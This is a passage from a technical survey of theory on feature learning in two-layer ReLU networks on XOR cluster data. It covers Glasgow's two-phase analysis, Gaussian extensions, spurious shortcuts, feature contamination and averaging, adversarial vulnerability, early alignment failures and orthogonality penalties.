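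They then trained a network of three neurons on the same data. It reached about 75% accuracy, the most that three bias-free ReLU neurons can achieve, and its neurons pointed along three of the four cluster means. When a large network received the three neurons' responses as input instead of the raw data, the delay disappeared. This experiment is stronger evidence than the histograms because it intervenes on the input, removing most of the noise so that a network can no longer memorise examples one at a time. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, one gradient step on this new input is enough to fit the training data and classify almost all new examples correctly. The theorem does not cover ordinary training on the raw data.

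Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reuses the noisy clusters in 40,000 dimensions with 5% of the labels flipped, alongside a parity task. Of the seven added mechanisms, the one that helped most consistently was a threshold that rises when a neuron is on too often and falls when it is on too rarely. Sparse connections came second. The experiments examine how to speed up generalisation and do not establish whether it lasts indefinitely.

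*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, 2025) describes the limit of training for networks with the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The paper is mainly about data with one cluster per class, but its convergence theorem also covers training sets whose examples are nearly orthogonal to one another and similar in length. With small starting weights and a suitable step size, all positive neurons converge to one direction and all negative neurons to another, and the decision boundary in the limit is linear.

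The high-dimensional XOR clusters of Xu and colleagues meet that description. A leaky ReLU network trained on them should therefore fit every label but reach only 50% accuracy on clean test data (own inference from the two theorems). The simplified case above suggests why. A positive ReLU neuron gains its own-class component because half of the −μ1 examples never activate it and so never reduce that component. A leaky neuron receives a gradient from every example, so the contributions of the +μ1 and −μ1 examples nearly cancel from the start.

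None of this work establishes what happens to an ordinary ReLU network on these clusters after step √n. The leaky case shows that neurons may never separate the classes, even when the data are nearly orthogonal and the network fits them perfectly.

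## Does the result survive when both layers are trained or the classes touch?

Frei and colleagues keep the output weights fixed in their proof and assume clusters so tight that a wide gap separates the classes. Glasgow trains both layers on data with a far weaker signal, and Braun and Imaizumi extend that work to classes that touch. In both settings, the own-class components still outgrow the opposite-class ones. But when the classes touch, a network whose neurons are perfectly orthogonal to the opposite class can still misclassify many inputs unless the groups of neurons are also equally strong.

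| | Frei and colleagues | Glasgow | Braun and Imaizumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tight clusters | Coordinates of ±1 | Gaussian |
| Gap between the classes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layers trained | First only | Both | Both |
| Training examples | The same ones at every step | A fresh batch at every step | A fresh batch at every step |
| Label noise in the theorem | Yes | No | No |

### A signal no stronger than any other coordinate

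In Glasgow's data, the label −x₁x₂ depends on two of the d coordinates, and the other d − 2 are just as large. With a thousand coordinates, the cluster mean accounts for 0.2% of an example's squared length, compared with about 96% (own calculation) in the two-dimensional experiment of Frei and colleagues.

Glasgow writes an example as x = z + ξ, where z is one of the four cluster means and ξ contains the remaining coordinates. The first section's split of a weight vector becomes w_sig, the own-class component written as a vector; w_opp, the opposite-class component; and w_⊥, the remainder, called w_rest above. The weight vectors w_j start in random directions with the same small length θ, and the output weights a_j start at +θ or −θ. The network's output is the average of a_jφ(⟨w_j, x⟩) over the neurons.

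### Phase one: finding the signal

While the output is close to zero, all examples have nearly the same loss weight and the neurons barely influence one another. Glasgow works out how one neuron moves by pairing examples:

1. The examples z + ξ and −z + ξ are equally likely and have the same label.
2. The neuron's inputs on them are ⟨w, ξ⟩ + ⟨w, z⟩ and ⟨w, ξ⟩ − ⟨w, z⟩. If ⟨w, ξ⟩ is the larger term in size, the neuron is on for both or off for both, and their effects along z cancel.
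3. If ⟨w, z⟩ is larger, the neuron is on for only one of them, the one whose cluster mean it leans towards. Only these pairs change the neuron's components along μ1 and μ2.
4. The term ⟨w, ξ⟩ varies roughly like a Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w_⊥‖. The share of pairs that count is therefore about √(2/π) |⟨w, z⟩| / ‖w_⊥‖, which is proportional to the component itself.

Examples of the neuron's own class pull it further in the direction it already leans, while examples of the other class push it back. With step size η, the average change in the plane of μ1 and μ2 is

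η |a| / (‖w‖√(2π)) × (w_sig − w_opp).

In this phase |a| stays close to ‖w‖, so each step multiplies w_sig by about 1 + 0.4η and w_opp by about 1 − 0.4η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, a typical neuron starts with both components at θ/100, and only about 1% of pairs affect them. After roughly 1,150 steps, w_sig reaches θ and w_opp has shrunk to θ/10,000. These last two figures are my own calculation, which ignores batch noise and the slower growth once w_sig is no longer small compared with w_⊥. On tight clusters, the neurons learned strong features in a single step.

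However, the output is not exactly zero, and the other neurons disturb this growth. A simple bound on the disturbance is far larger than the signal's gradient, which is only about |a|/√d at the start. The proof still works because, by the pairing argument, most of the disturbance along μ1 and μ2 cancels too. For a substantial fraction of neurons, the remaining disturbance is smaller than the signal.

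Phase one takes on the order of log(d)/η steps. By the end, for each of the four cluster means, at least 10% of all neurons have a large own-class component pointing towards it. Their combined contribution to the margin at that mean satisfies

signal contribution ≫ average of ‖w_⊥ + w_opp‖² over all neurons.

Both sides of the condition are on the same scale, because a neuron's output is its output weight times a component of its weight vector, and |a| never exceeds ‖w‖. The condition applies to the network as a whole, so many individual neurons may still point in poor directions.

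### How many examples this takes

Glasgow's count of about d examples omits a factor of polylog(d), some power of log d. The neural tangent kernel needs about d² because kernel methods need at least on the order of d^D examples to learn degree-D polynomials of this kind, and XOR has degree two.

Glasgow also shows that a method that treats all rotations of the data alike cannot succeed with far fewer examples. With at most d/log²(d) examples, such a method mislabels at least 3% of new inputs, averaged over the possible pairs of coordinates that determine the label. Ordinary gradient descent from rotationally symmetric random weights is one such method.

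The advantage over kernels is asymptotic. At the largest step size and smallest batch the theorem allows, training uses about C·d·(log d)^(2C+1) examples in total, where C is an unspecified constant. If C were only 2, that would be about 31 million examples for d = 1,000, which is more than d² (own arithmetic).

### Phase two: keeping the signal ahead

Once the outputs grow, the neurons interact through the loss weights. Glasgow shows that the network stays signal-heavy, meaning that w_sig dominates in the heavy neurons and the other neurons are too small to matter.

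A heavy positive neuron along +μ1 is on for nearly every example at +μ1 and off for nearly every one at −μ1. The examples at +μ1 increase w_sig, and their ξ parts average out. At ±μ2 the own-class component has no effect, so the sign of ⟨w_opp, z⟩ + ⟨w_⊥, ξ⟩ determines whether the neuron is on. If the second term is larger in magnitude, the neuron is on for examples whose ξ has a positive inner product with w_⊥. Those examples have label −1, so they push the neuron away, which shrinks w_⊥. If the first term is larger, the same mechanism shrinks w_opp.

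The opposite-class component can grow for a while when w_⊥ determines which examples activate the neuron. The neuron is then on for about half the examples at +μ2 and half of those at −μ2, and their pushes along μ2 cancel only if the two clusters have equal loss weights. If the network does worse at −μ2, the net push is towards +μ2, even if the neuron's component along μ2 already points that way. Glasgow handles this by proving that a weighted sum of ‖w_⊥‖² and ‖w_opp‖² falls, with a much larger weight on ‖w_⊥‖².

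Training also evens out the margins across clusters, because the cluster with the smallest margin has the largest loss weight. If two clusters have margins of 1 and 3, the signal for the cluster with margin 1 grows about 5.7 times as fast in relative terms (own calculation). Eventually all four margins are large, and the expected loss on new data tends to zero as d grows.

### Why it helps to train the output weights

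In a heavy neuron, w_sig grows at a rate proportional to |a|, and |a| grows at a rate proportional to ‖w_sig‖, so both grow exponentially. Neurons outside the heavy set have an exponential growth rate no higher than that of the signal for the weakest cluster, so those that start small stay small in comparison.

With fixed output weights this feedback disappears. A neuron's weight vector then gains a roughly constant amount per step, however long it already is, and small neurons can catch up. The following example compares a heavy neuron with one a hundredth of its length, when the smaller one grows as fast as the bounds allow (own calculation, with constant loss weights):

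| | Heavy neuron's largest output | Small neuron's largest output | Small as a share of heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights fixed at 1, start | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Output weights fixed at 1, end | 10 | 9.01 | 90% |
| Both layers trained, start | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Both layers trained, end | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

In both cases the heavy neuron's weight vector becomes ten times as long. Glasgow notes in Remark 4.3 that if only the first layer were trained, neurons outside the heavy set might eventually make up a non-negligible part of the network.

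This seems to clash with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, who train only the first layer and still obtain near-orthogonality. But the remark is about what Glasgow's proof techniques can show, and it gives no example of training that fails. Tight clusters also remove the danger in several ways:

- After one step nearly all neurons have a strong own-class component, whereas Glasgow's first phase guarantees this for only 10% of neurons per cluster. Few neurons are left that could catch up.
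- The corrective push holds the opposite-class component below a fixed limit, so linear growth of the own-class component is enough to overtake it.
- Training stops while every loss weight is still at least 0.068. The clusters have no time to develop the very unequal losses that could feed the wrong component.

Frei and colleagues believe that their analysis could be extended to training both layers, but do not attempt it. Glasgow's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes clean labels and training that never reuses an example, so the network has no flipped labels to memorise.

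### When the classes touch

Braun and Imaizumi replace the ±1 coordinates with Gaussian ones and label each input −sgn(x₁x₂). The inputs no longer form clusters. The directions ±μ1 and ±μ2 now run through the middle of the four quadrants of the (x₁, x₂) plane, and the two coordinate axes form the class boundary. Every example in Glasgow's data is at distance 1 from this boundary, whereas about 15% of the Gaussian inputs are within 0.1 of it (own calculation), and some are arbitrarily close.

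The early gradient nevertheless has the same form. Averaging over Gaussian inputs, Braun and Imaizumi find that the change per step in the plane is approximately

0.25 η |a| / ‖w_⊥‖ × (w_sig − w_opp).

The two signs come from the shape of the classes. Along μ1, the coordinates of the positive inputs have a mean square of 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, and those of the negative inputs have a mean square of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Along μ2 the numbers are reversed. By the pairing argument, an input's effect on a component grows with the square of its coordinate in that direction. For a positive neuron, the pull from positive inputs is therefore stronger than the push from negative inputs along μ1, and weaker along μ2.

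Because |a| is again close to ‖w_⊥‖, the own-class component grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step. Without batch noise, the opposite-class component would shrink at the same rate. For real batches, the lemma proves only that the opposite-class component stays near its starting size or below a small threshold, while the own-class component grows exponentially.

### Why the neurons must also be balanced

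The later part of Glasgow's argument does not carry over directly to Gaussian inputs, because Gaussian negative examples have a component along μ1. With ±1 coordinates they have none, so they cannot reduce a positive neuron's own-class component. Glasgow warns that the signal could grow in the wrong direction if the margins of the four clusters became very unequal.

Imbalance also harms predictions, even when every neuron is exactly orthogonal to the opposite class. Suppose the positive neurons are twice as strong as the negative ones, so that the network computes 2|⟨μ1, x⟩| − |⟨μ2, x⟩|. The network still labels all four of Glasgow's clusters correctly. But the boundary turns by about 18 degrees, so the network mislabels 20% of Gaussian inputs (own calculation).

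Once w_sig is comparable to w_⊥, individual neurons are hard to track because they grow at different rates depending on how they started. Braun and Imaizumi therefore sort them into four blocks by their starting weights: positive neurons leaning towards +μ1 or −μ1, and negative neurons leaning towards +μ2 or −μ2. A block's mass is the average of |a|‖w_sig‖ over its neurons.

The blocks stay nearly equal because of a symmetry. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees turns μ1 into μ2 and flips every label. If one neuron is the rotated copy of another and has the opposite output weight, their early gradients are rotated copies too. In an infinitely wide network trained on exact averages, the four masses would remain identical during this phase. For finite networks and batches, Braun and Imaizumi prove that the relative differences are at most 1/(log d)^c, and larger batches allow a larger c.

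### The second phase and the slow loss bound

Braun and Imaizumi then simplify the gradient twice. They first compute each input's loss weight from its position z in the plane alone, as Glasgow does, which is accurate because w_⊥ is small in the heavy neurons. Then they replace the network in that calculation with an "oracle" whose blocks are perfectly aligned and equally strong:

f_oracle(z) = N (|⟨μ1, z⟩| − |⟨μ2, z⟩|).

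This is the ideal classifier from the first section multiplied by the average block mass N. The error of the first simplification depends on the average of |a|‖w_⊥‖, and the error of the second depends on N times the imbalance between blocks.

Under the oracle, N grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ηg per step. Braun and Imaizumi call g the "average margin", although it measures the net pull on a neuron along its own axis. It is the average over inputs of the loss weight times the neuron's response, counted as positive for the neuron's own class and negative for the other. As N increases, only inputs near the boundary keep a noticeable loss weight. Positive and negative inputs lie side by side there, so their pulls nearly cancel and growth slows.

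The published lemma bounds g above and below by multiples of 1/N³. For the oracle, g is about 0.46/N² when N is large (own calculation), so the upper bound appears to be too low. The argument that N keeps growing uses only the lower bound, which still holds. The argument shows that N reaches the order of log log d within about (log log d)⁴/η steps.

To bound the loss, Braun and Imaizumi set aside a strip around the boundary of half-width ε = 1/√(log log d):

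1. An input falls inside the strip with probability of order ε, and the oracle's loss there is at most a constant.
2. Outside the strip the margin is at least of order εN, or √(log log d), so the loss is exponentially small in that quantity.
3. The difference between the real network and the oracle adds less than order ε.

The expected loss is therefore O(1/√(log log d)). This bound falls very slowly as the dimension d grows. The value of 1/√(log log d) is 0.73 for d = 600 and still 0.43 for d = 10¹⁰⁰ (own arithmetic).

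Part of this slowness comes from the proof. The oracle's loss is about 1.9/N for large N, so with N of order log log d the bound could be tightened by removing its square root (own calculation). The rest comes from the lack of a gap between the classes. At N = 10 the oracle's loss on Gaussian inputs is about 0.17, but it would be about 0.00009 if every input had a margin of 10. The oracle labels every input correctly in both cases, so the extra loss comes from correct answers with tiny margins.

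The guarantee is much stronger for classification. If both |x₁| and |x₂| exceed a fixed ε, the trained network mislabels the input with probability at most exp(−C(log d)^c), for constants C and c greater than 1.

### What the experiments found

In their main experiment, Braun and Imaizumi trained 400 neurons on 600-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with θ = η = 0.01. The block masses grew at similar rates, and the total of |a|‖w_⊥‖ stayed small. The network misclassified only points extremely close to the boundary. The plots show neurons gathering along four directions, but they omit neurons with a weak initial own-class component, so they do not show whether every neuron aligned.

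Further runs used 100 neurons, 120 dimensions and a step size of 0.05, and lasted up to a million epochs. Training also succeeded on two input distributions that are symmetric across the four directions, one uniform on [−1, 1] in each coordinate and the other made of Gaussian XOR clusters.

When the variance along μ1 was five times that along μ2, the network still learned the right boundary, but its neurons pointed in disordered directions. The early gradient may explain why. With unit variance in the remaining directions, it shrinks a positive neuron's opposite-class component about 64 times more slowly than when the variances are equal, and negative neurons gain their own-class component equally slowly (own calculation). A correct boundary therefore doesn't prove that each neuron has aligned with its own axis.

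Another run replaced the XOR labels with sgn(x₂ − sin x₁). The network learned an almost straight boundary and stopped improving after about 5,000 epochs. This is weak evidence about training, because a bias-free ReLU network gives the same label to every point on a ray from the origin, so it cannot represent a wavy boundary (own observation).

Label noise did more damage. Flipping 5% of the labels clearly raised the test loss, and the weight vectors no longer lay along their orthogonal axes, though the decision boundary shifted only slightly. The network of Frei and colleagues tolerated 15% label noise, but on separated clusters and after only 3,000 steps.

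## When does training keep a spurious direction?

On XOR cluster data, gradient descent removes a positive neuron's component along μ2 because almost every example on which this component activates the neuron has label −1. Another direction can survive if most of the examples on which it activates the neuron have the neuron's own label, or if the neuron is inactive on the examples that would reduce it. The opposite-class component does not cause the failure in any of the cases below, so keeping the neurons orthogonal to the opposite class would not have prevented it.

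### A shortcut that agrees with most labels

LaBonte and Muthukumar start from Glasgow's ±1 coordinates, with the label −x₁x₂, and make x₃ equal the label with probability 1 − λ and its opposite with probability λ, where λ < ½. Using x₃ as the prediction is then a shortcut with accuracy 1 − λ, and x₃ has a correlation of 1 − 2λ with the label. At λ = 0.1, the accuracy is 90% and the correlation is 0.8. There is no label noise, so the XOR rule gets every example right, both in the majority group, where x₃ equals the label, and in the minority group, where it doesn't.

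Their theorem covers a very strong shortcut, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. They train both layers on a fresh batch at every step, for about as many steps as Glasgow needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. With high probability, the final network correctly classifies all but a fraction d^−C of majority examples and misclassifies all but a fraction d^−C of minority examples, for a large constant C. Its overall error on data like the training data is about λ, so an average test score hardly reflects the errors on minority examples.

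The network does not fail for lack of counterexamples. For d = 1,000, the theorem needs batches of more than 100 million examples, so even at λ = 0.01 each batch contains over a million minority examples (own arithmetic). They fail to correct the network because the majority outweighs them. The following table compares the directions in which a positive neuron can lean:

| Lean of a positive neuron | Examples it helps to switch on | Share of them with label +1 | Effect of training |
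|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +μ1 | Those at +μ1 | 100% | The component grows |
| Towards +μ2 | Those at +μ2 | 0% | The component shrinks |
| Towards x₃ = +1 | Those with x₃ = +1 | 1 − λ | The component grows |
| Towards x₃ = −1 | Those with x₃ = −1 | λ | The component shrinks, then changes sign |

At λ = 0.1, nine examples pull a positive neuron towards x₃ = +1 for every one that pushes it away.

### Why the shortcut comes first

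A neuron's shortcut component also grows faster at first. Early in training, each step moves it by about η|a|(½ − λ), regardless of its current size, where η is the step size and a the output weight. By Glasgow's pairing argument, the own-class component grows in proportion to its own size, which is tiny at first. With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the pull along the shortcut is initially about 100 times as strong as the pull along the own-class direction (own calculation).

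LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, every neuron's shortcut component takes the sign of its output weight. With a step size of 0.01 and the values above, a typical component that starts with the wrong sign needs two or three steps (own calculation).
2. The shortcut component and the output weight then increase each other's growth, so both grow exponentially. The shortcut component reaches the neuron's starting length after about 220 steps, compared with the roughly 1,150 steps that the own-class component needed in the earlier example without a shortcut (own calculation). Once it dominates the rest of the weights, the network's answer is the sign of x₃ on nearly every input.
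3. For the rest of training, the shortcut component grows more and more slowly, while the own-class component barely grows at all.

Two effects limit the own-class component in the last phase. The majority examples have large margins by then, so their loss weights are small. The shortcut also determines whether a neuron is on, so the contributions of mirror-image examples cancel along the neuron's own axis, as they do for the corrective push.

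The opposite-class component stays small for the same reasons, so each neuron ends up nearly orthogonal to both the opposite class and its own. Nearly all of its useful response is along x₃. Only a constraint on the x₃ direction would change the predictions, since removing what is left of the opposite-class component has no effect on them.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simpler model of training, the neural tangent kernel approximation. In this model, the network also learns the shortcut faster than the real feature at the start if the shortcut's strength, discounted for how often it disagrees with the label, exceeds the real feature's strength. The approximation can explain this early lead but not how a growing shortcut stops neurons from turning towards the signal, because features barely move in it.

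### When the signal catches up

Minority examples affect the shortcut component much as flipped labels affected the clusters earlier. By the same calculation, their pull balances the majority's when the majority margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 2.2 at λ = 0.1. Beyond this point, the shortcut component would start to shrink. The theorem requires such a small λ because training must end before then.

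LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with 100 dimensions, ten neurons, a step size of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. In a run with λ = 0.1, the shortcut component dominated every neuron. With a large enough λ, it grew and then shrank, and several neurons acquired a strong own-class component around step 500. The neurons split into two groups, one following the signal and the other the shortcut. The shortcut component never disappeared completely. In runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly when λ was large enough.

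They do not have a full theory for constant λ, but they solve an idealised model of a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached its balance point, the own-class component grows exponentially in ηt, where t is the number of steps, at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

Applied to the settings of the simulations, with an own-class component that starts at 0.001, the model gives these delays (own calculation):

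| λ | Majority margin at the balance point | Steps from there until the own-class component overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | about 11,400 |

In this model, any fixed share of counterexamples eventually stops the shortcut from being the network's main feature, but this takes longer when counterexamples are rarer. If training stops before then, the shortcut remains the main feature. The model becomes unreliable as λ approaches ½, where the shortcut becomes useless and the problem is nearly the one Glasgow studies. Because the model ties the output weight to the shortcut, it predicts very slow learning there (own observation).

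The proofs apply to data with ±1 coordinates, one signal and one shortcut. Real data may contain many signals and many shortcuts, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave that case open.

### A feature that both classes share

A shortcut helps to predict the label, but neurons can also accumulate features that have no correlation with it, as *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows.

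The inputs combine many orthogonal features of two kinds. The core features have the same sign as the label, so they always identify the class. The background features have random strengths between 0 and 1, whatever the label. A two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights is trained on this data, then tested on inputs whose background strengths lie between −1 and 0. The core features do not change, so a network that did not depend on the background features would still classify the test inputs correctly.

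Training adds the background to a neuron's weights in four steps:

1. Each example of the neuron's own class that switches it on adds some of the background to its weights.
2. Each example of the other class that switches it on subtracts some.
3. At the start, both classes activate the neuron about equally often, and the two effects roughly cancel.
4. As the neuron picks up the core features, it turns on for nearly all of its own class and off for nearly all of the other. Only the additions remain.

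The selectivity that makes the neuron useful therefore also lets the background accumulate. Without the ReLU, every example would contribute to every update and the cancellation would last. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a linear network, each background component stays at about 1/√d or less.

A two-coordinate example shows why this does no harm until the data change (own calculation). Suppose that the first coordinate equals the label and the second, the background, is 1 in every training example. A positive neuron that is on only for label +1 moves along (1, 1) at every step, and a negative neuron moves along (−1, 1). With these weights, the outputs are as follows:

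| Input | True label | Positive neuron | Negative neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), training | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1), training | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 0), background removed | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), background removed | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1), background reversed | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), background reversed | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the training data, the background doubles the margin because it always strengthens the correct neuron, which is already active. Reducing the loss therefore does not require removing it. When the background reverses, it cancels the core feature inside each neuron, and the network can no longer classify examples from either class. For the full model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss on data like the training data tends to zero, while the loss after the shift stays of constant order, up to logarithmic factors.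 Weight decay of the strength they allow does not prevent this.

Training does not correct the neuron here because only examples of the opposite class could correct it, and they do not activate it. Orthogonality to the opposite class would not help. In the example above, it would even preserve the contamination, since the contaminated weights (1, 1) are exactly orthogonal to the opposite class's examples at (−1, 1).

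With XOR clusters, by contrast, training should keep a neuron's weight on a shared background feature near zero. Suppose every example around the four means also had the same positive background coordinate. A positive neuron along +μ1 is active on that whole cluster, a quarter of the data, and on about half of each negative cluster, another quarter in total. The positive examples increase the neuron's background weight and the negative examples decrease it by the same amount, so the updates cancel. If the weight became positive, the neuron would activate on more negative examples, which would push the weight back down, and the reverse would happen if it became negative (own calculation, with equal loss weights and no label noise). An ideal XOR neuron's weak response to the other class therefore prevents this kind of contamination.

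### Evidence from image models

Zhang and colleagues first confirmed the mechanism on synthetic data. The training loss approached zero, the loss after the shift stayed high, and the background components grew along with the core ones. The same happened with other activation functions, with adaptive optimisers, and with a nonlinear relation between the core features and the label.

They also trained image networks from scratch to copy the internal representations of large pre-trained models such as CLIP, which copes unusually well with changes in the type of image. The tests covered six pre-trained models and eight datasets. On familiar types of image, the copies did about as well as the originals. On the shifted ImageNet-based datasets, the copies closed only about half of the average gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did even worse on iWildCam and DomainNet.

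The copies learned from good representations, so a poor training target doesn't explain the gap. Their neurons were also more class-selective than those of random networks, and this selectivity fell on shifted images, as the theory predicts. But other differences between training a copy and training the original could also produce the gap.

A more controlled test added red background pixels, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images. A deep network trained on these images learned features that differed clearly in colour from those learned on the original images. This shows that deep networks can learn an irrelevant feature, but the published comparison is visual and does not measure how much the feature lowers accuracy.

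### Neurons that average the clusters of their own class

Mixing can also happen entirely within the right class. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies k clusters with orthogonal means of length √d and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each direction. Each class has several clusters. Unlike in XOR, no two means are opposites, so a linear classifier can separate the classes.

With small starting weights and fixed output weights, every training example activates all the neurons of its class from the first step. Because the margins stay balanced across examples, each step then pulls a positive neuron towards all the positive means at almost the same rate, and its weights approach a multiple of the sum of those means. Its components along the opposite class's means stay close to zero, while its own-class components keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. In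 XOR, by contrast, the pulls towards +μ1 and −μ1 would cancel in such a sum, so a neuron can grow only by aligning more with one of the two means than the other.

The resulting network gets nearly every new example right, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can flip its answer. An idealised version shows how large the change must be (own calculation, leaving out the noise). Write S₊ for the sum of the positive means and S₋ for the sum of the negative ones, so that the network is

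f(x) = φ(⟨S₊, x⟩) − φ(⟨S₋, x⟩).

1. At a positive mean, the first term is d and the second is zero.
2. The attacker adds ε(S₋ − S₊) to the input. This removes a little of every positive mean and adds a little of every negative one.
3. The first term falls by ε times d for each positive cluster, and the second rises by ε times d for each negative cluster. The output becomes d(1 − εk).
4. The answer flips when ε exceeds 1/k. Since S₋ − S₊ has length √(kd), the change to the input then has length √(d/k).

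Any two cluster means are √(2d) apart, and the attack is only 1/√(2k) times as long, or 22% of that distance for ten clusters and 7% for a hundred. In the synthetic experiment of Li and colleagues, with k = 10 and d = 3,072, an attack of length 17.5 would be enough, while the means are 78 apart. Random noise already puts a typical example about 55 away from its own mean, but this doesn't change the classification because very little of the noise lies along the direction of the attack.

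The idealised neurons are exactly orthogonal to every mean of the opposite class, and the attack still works. The corrective push also has nothing to correct, because every example is correctly labelled and only positive examples pull on a positive neuron. The weakness comes from sensitivity to k directions at once, so many small changes add up.

### How general the attack is

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, had already proved a related result without tracking the weights during training. They trained both layers by gradient flow on clusters with nearly orthogonal means. Earlier theorems show that once the average training loss falls below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example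 a margin of at least 1.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues show that every network satisfying those conditions, whatever its width, classifies new data well but is vulnerable to attack. The attack again uses the sum of the positive means minus the sum of the negative means, subtracting a multiple of this vector from positive examples and adding it to negative examples. The length of this perturbation is at most of order √(d/k) when each class has a fixed share of the clusters. The direction depends only on the data distribution, so a single vector flips the predicted class of nearly all inputs, and it works on every network to which training could converge.

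A network can avoid this weakness on the same data by using one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μ/d and a bias of −2, where μ is the cluster's mean. At that mean the neuron's input is 4 − 2 = 2, and at the other means it is close to −2, so the neuron is off. Only one neuron can therefore affect the output near any example. With high probability, flipping this network's answer takes an input change longer than √d/8, a bound that does not shrink as the number of clusters, k, grows. If the attack on the averaging network has length √(d/k), it is shorter than this bound only when k exceeds 64 (own arithmetic), though the robust network may withstand larger changes than the bound guarantees.

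Li and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches a robust solution when each example is labeled with its cluster instead of its class. They train a network to predict the cluster, then combine its outputs into a two-class answer. Each neuron lines up with a single cluster mean, and the network withstands input changes of order √d. Cluster labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts the clusters perfectly but is still easy to attack.

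The theorem assumes a dimension of at least order k¹⁰. The experiments used far smaller dimensions, but the networks trained on synthetic data still averaged their clusters as predicted. Li and colleagues also trained deep networks on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten classes resisted attacks on a two-class version of the task better than networks trained directly on the two classes. This fits the theory, but ten labels also give a network more information than two, so the test does not isolate the effect of averaging.

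### When alignment leaves no neuron to make the correction

In the cases so far, training reaches a low loss on most or all of the data. Boursier and Flammarion show that the early turning of neurons, which gave XOR networks their four useful directions, can also leave a network unable to fit three data points.

Their example is a regression task, in which the network predicts a number and pays half the squared error. In a slightly simplified form, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. A second input coordinate, always equal to 1, serves as a bias. Two neurons solve the task, since |u| = φ(u) + φ(−u). From small starting weights, however, training goes as follows:

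1. During the early phase, all positive neurons that respond to any of the points turn towards the same direction, the average of the inputs weighted by their targets. A neuron pointing there is on for all three points.
2. On these points, such neurons are linear, so together they can only fit a straight line. They grow until they reach the best one, which is flat at 2/3.
3. The errors that remain are 1/3 at each end and −2/3 in the middle. Their pulls on a neuron that is on for all three points add up to zero, so training stops.

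The loss falls from 1/3 to 1/9 and stays there (own calculation for the simplified points). A new positive neuron that responded only to one end would reduce the loss further, but none remains because the early phase turned all positive neurons away from such directions. Negative neurons can't help, because a ReLU neuron's response in the middle is never larger than its average response at the two ends. A negative neuron that lowered the prediction in the middle would therefore lower the average prediction at the ends by at least as much (own calculation).

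Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens for a range of similar data sets and for networks with any number of neurons. In their experiment, the network still fit the straight line after two million steps. Earlier guarantees that very wide networks reach the lowest possible loss require the neurons to keep covering all directions, but the early phase of training can destroy that coverage when the network uses ReLUs and the data set is finite.

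In this regression task, many errors remain, but their contributions to each active neuron's gradient cancel out. Orthogonality to the opposite class does not directly apply to regression, which has no classes. Constraining each neuron's direction would also not address the cause, because the network needs neurons that differ from one another.

Whether early alignment does harm depends on the data. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, study the orthogonally separable data discussed earlier, where each class needs only one direction. They prove that the early phase produces this direction within a time of order log(n)/√μ, where μ here is the smallest cosine between two examples after multiplying each by its label. If at least one neuron then responds to each class, the loss falls to zero. The three-point task needs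 two directions for the positive neurons, but early alignment produces only one.

Larger starting weights would keep more directions available, but they can also bring training closer to the regime in which features barely move. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice. The example also depends on the balance between the layers. If the output weights start smaller than the input weights, some can change sign early in training, and the network then reaches the exact solution. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures in classification but leave the question open.

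## Can orthogonality be imposed instead of left to training?

In the proof by Frei and colleagues, gradient descent produces near-orthogonality without any added penalty or constraint. Where gradient descent fails to correct the weights, as it does with a strong shortcut, one could try adding a penalty or constraint to enforce orthogonality.

Imposing orthogonality can mean three different things. The first is keeping each neuron orthogonal to the other class's means, as in the proof. The second is keeping the neurons orthogonal to each other, which is what "orthogonal regularisation" normally means. The third is deleting an unwanted direction from the data or from a network's internal representation, so that later layers can't respond to it.

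### Neurons orthogonal to each other

Orthogonal regularisation, as *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) defines it, pushes the rows or columns of a weight matrix towards right angles. If the rows of W are the neurons' weight vectors, a common penalty is

‖WWᵀ − I‖²_F,

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the rows have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal.

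Orthogonality penalties are usually used for purposes unrelated to classes. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018) uses them to make deep image networks easier to train. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses one to keep neurons diverse while an agent learns a series of tasks. The penalty kept the neurons' weight vectors almost uncorrelated, whereas without it they soon collapsed into a few directions.

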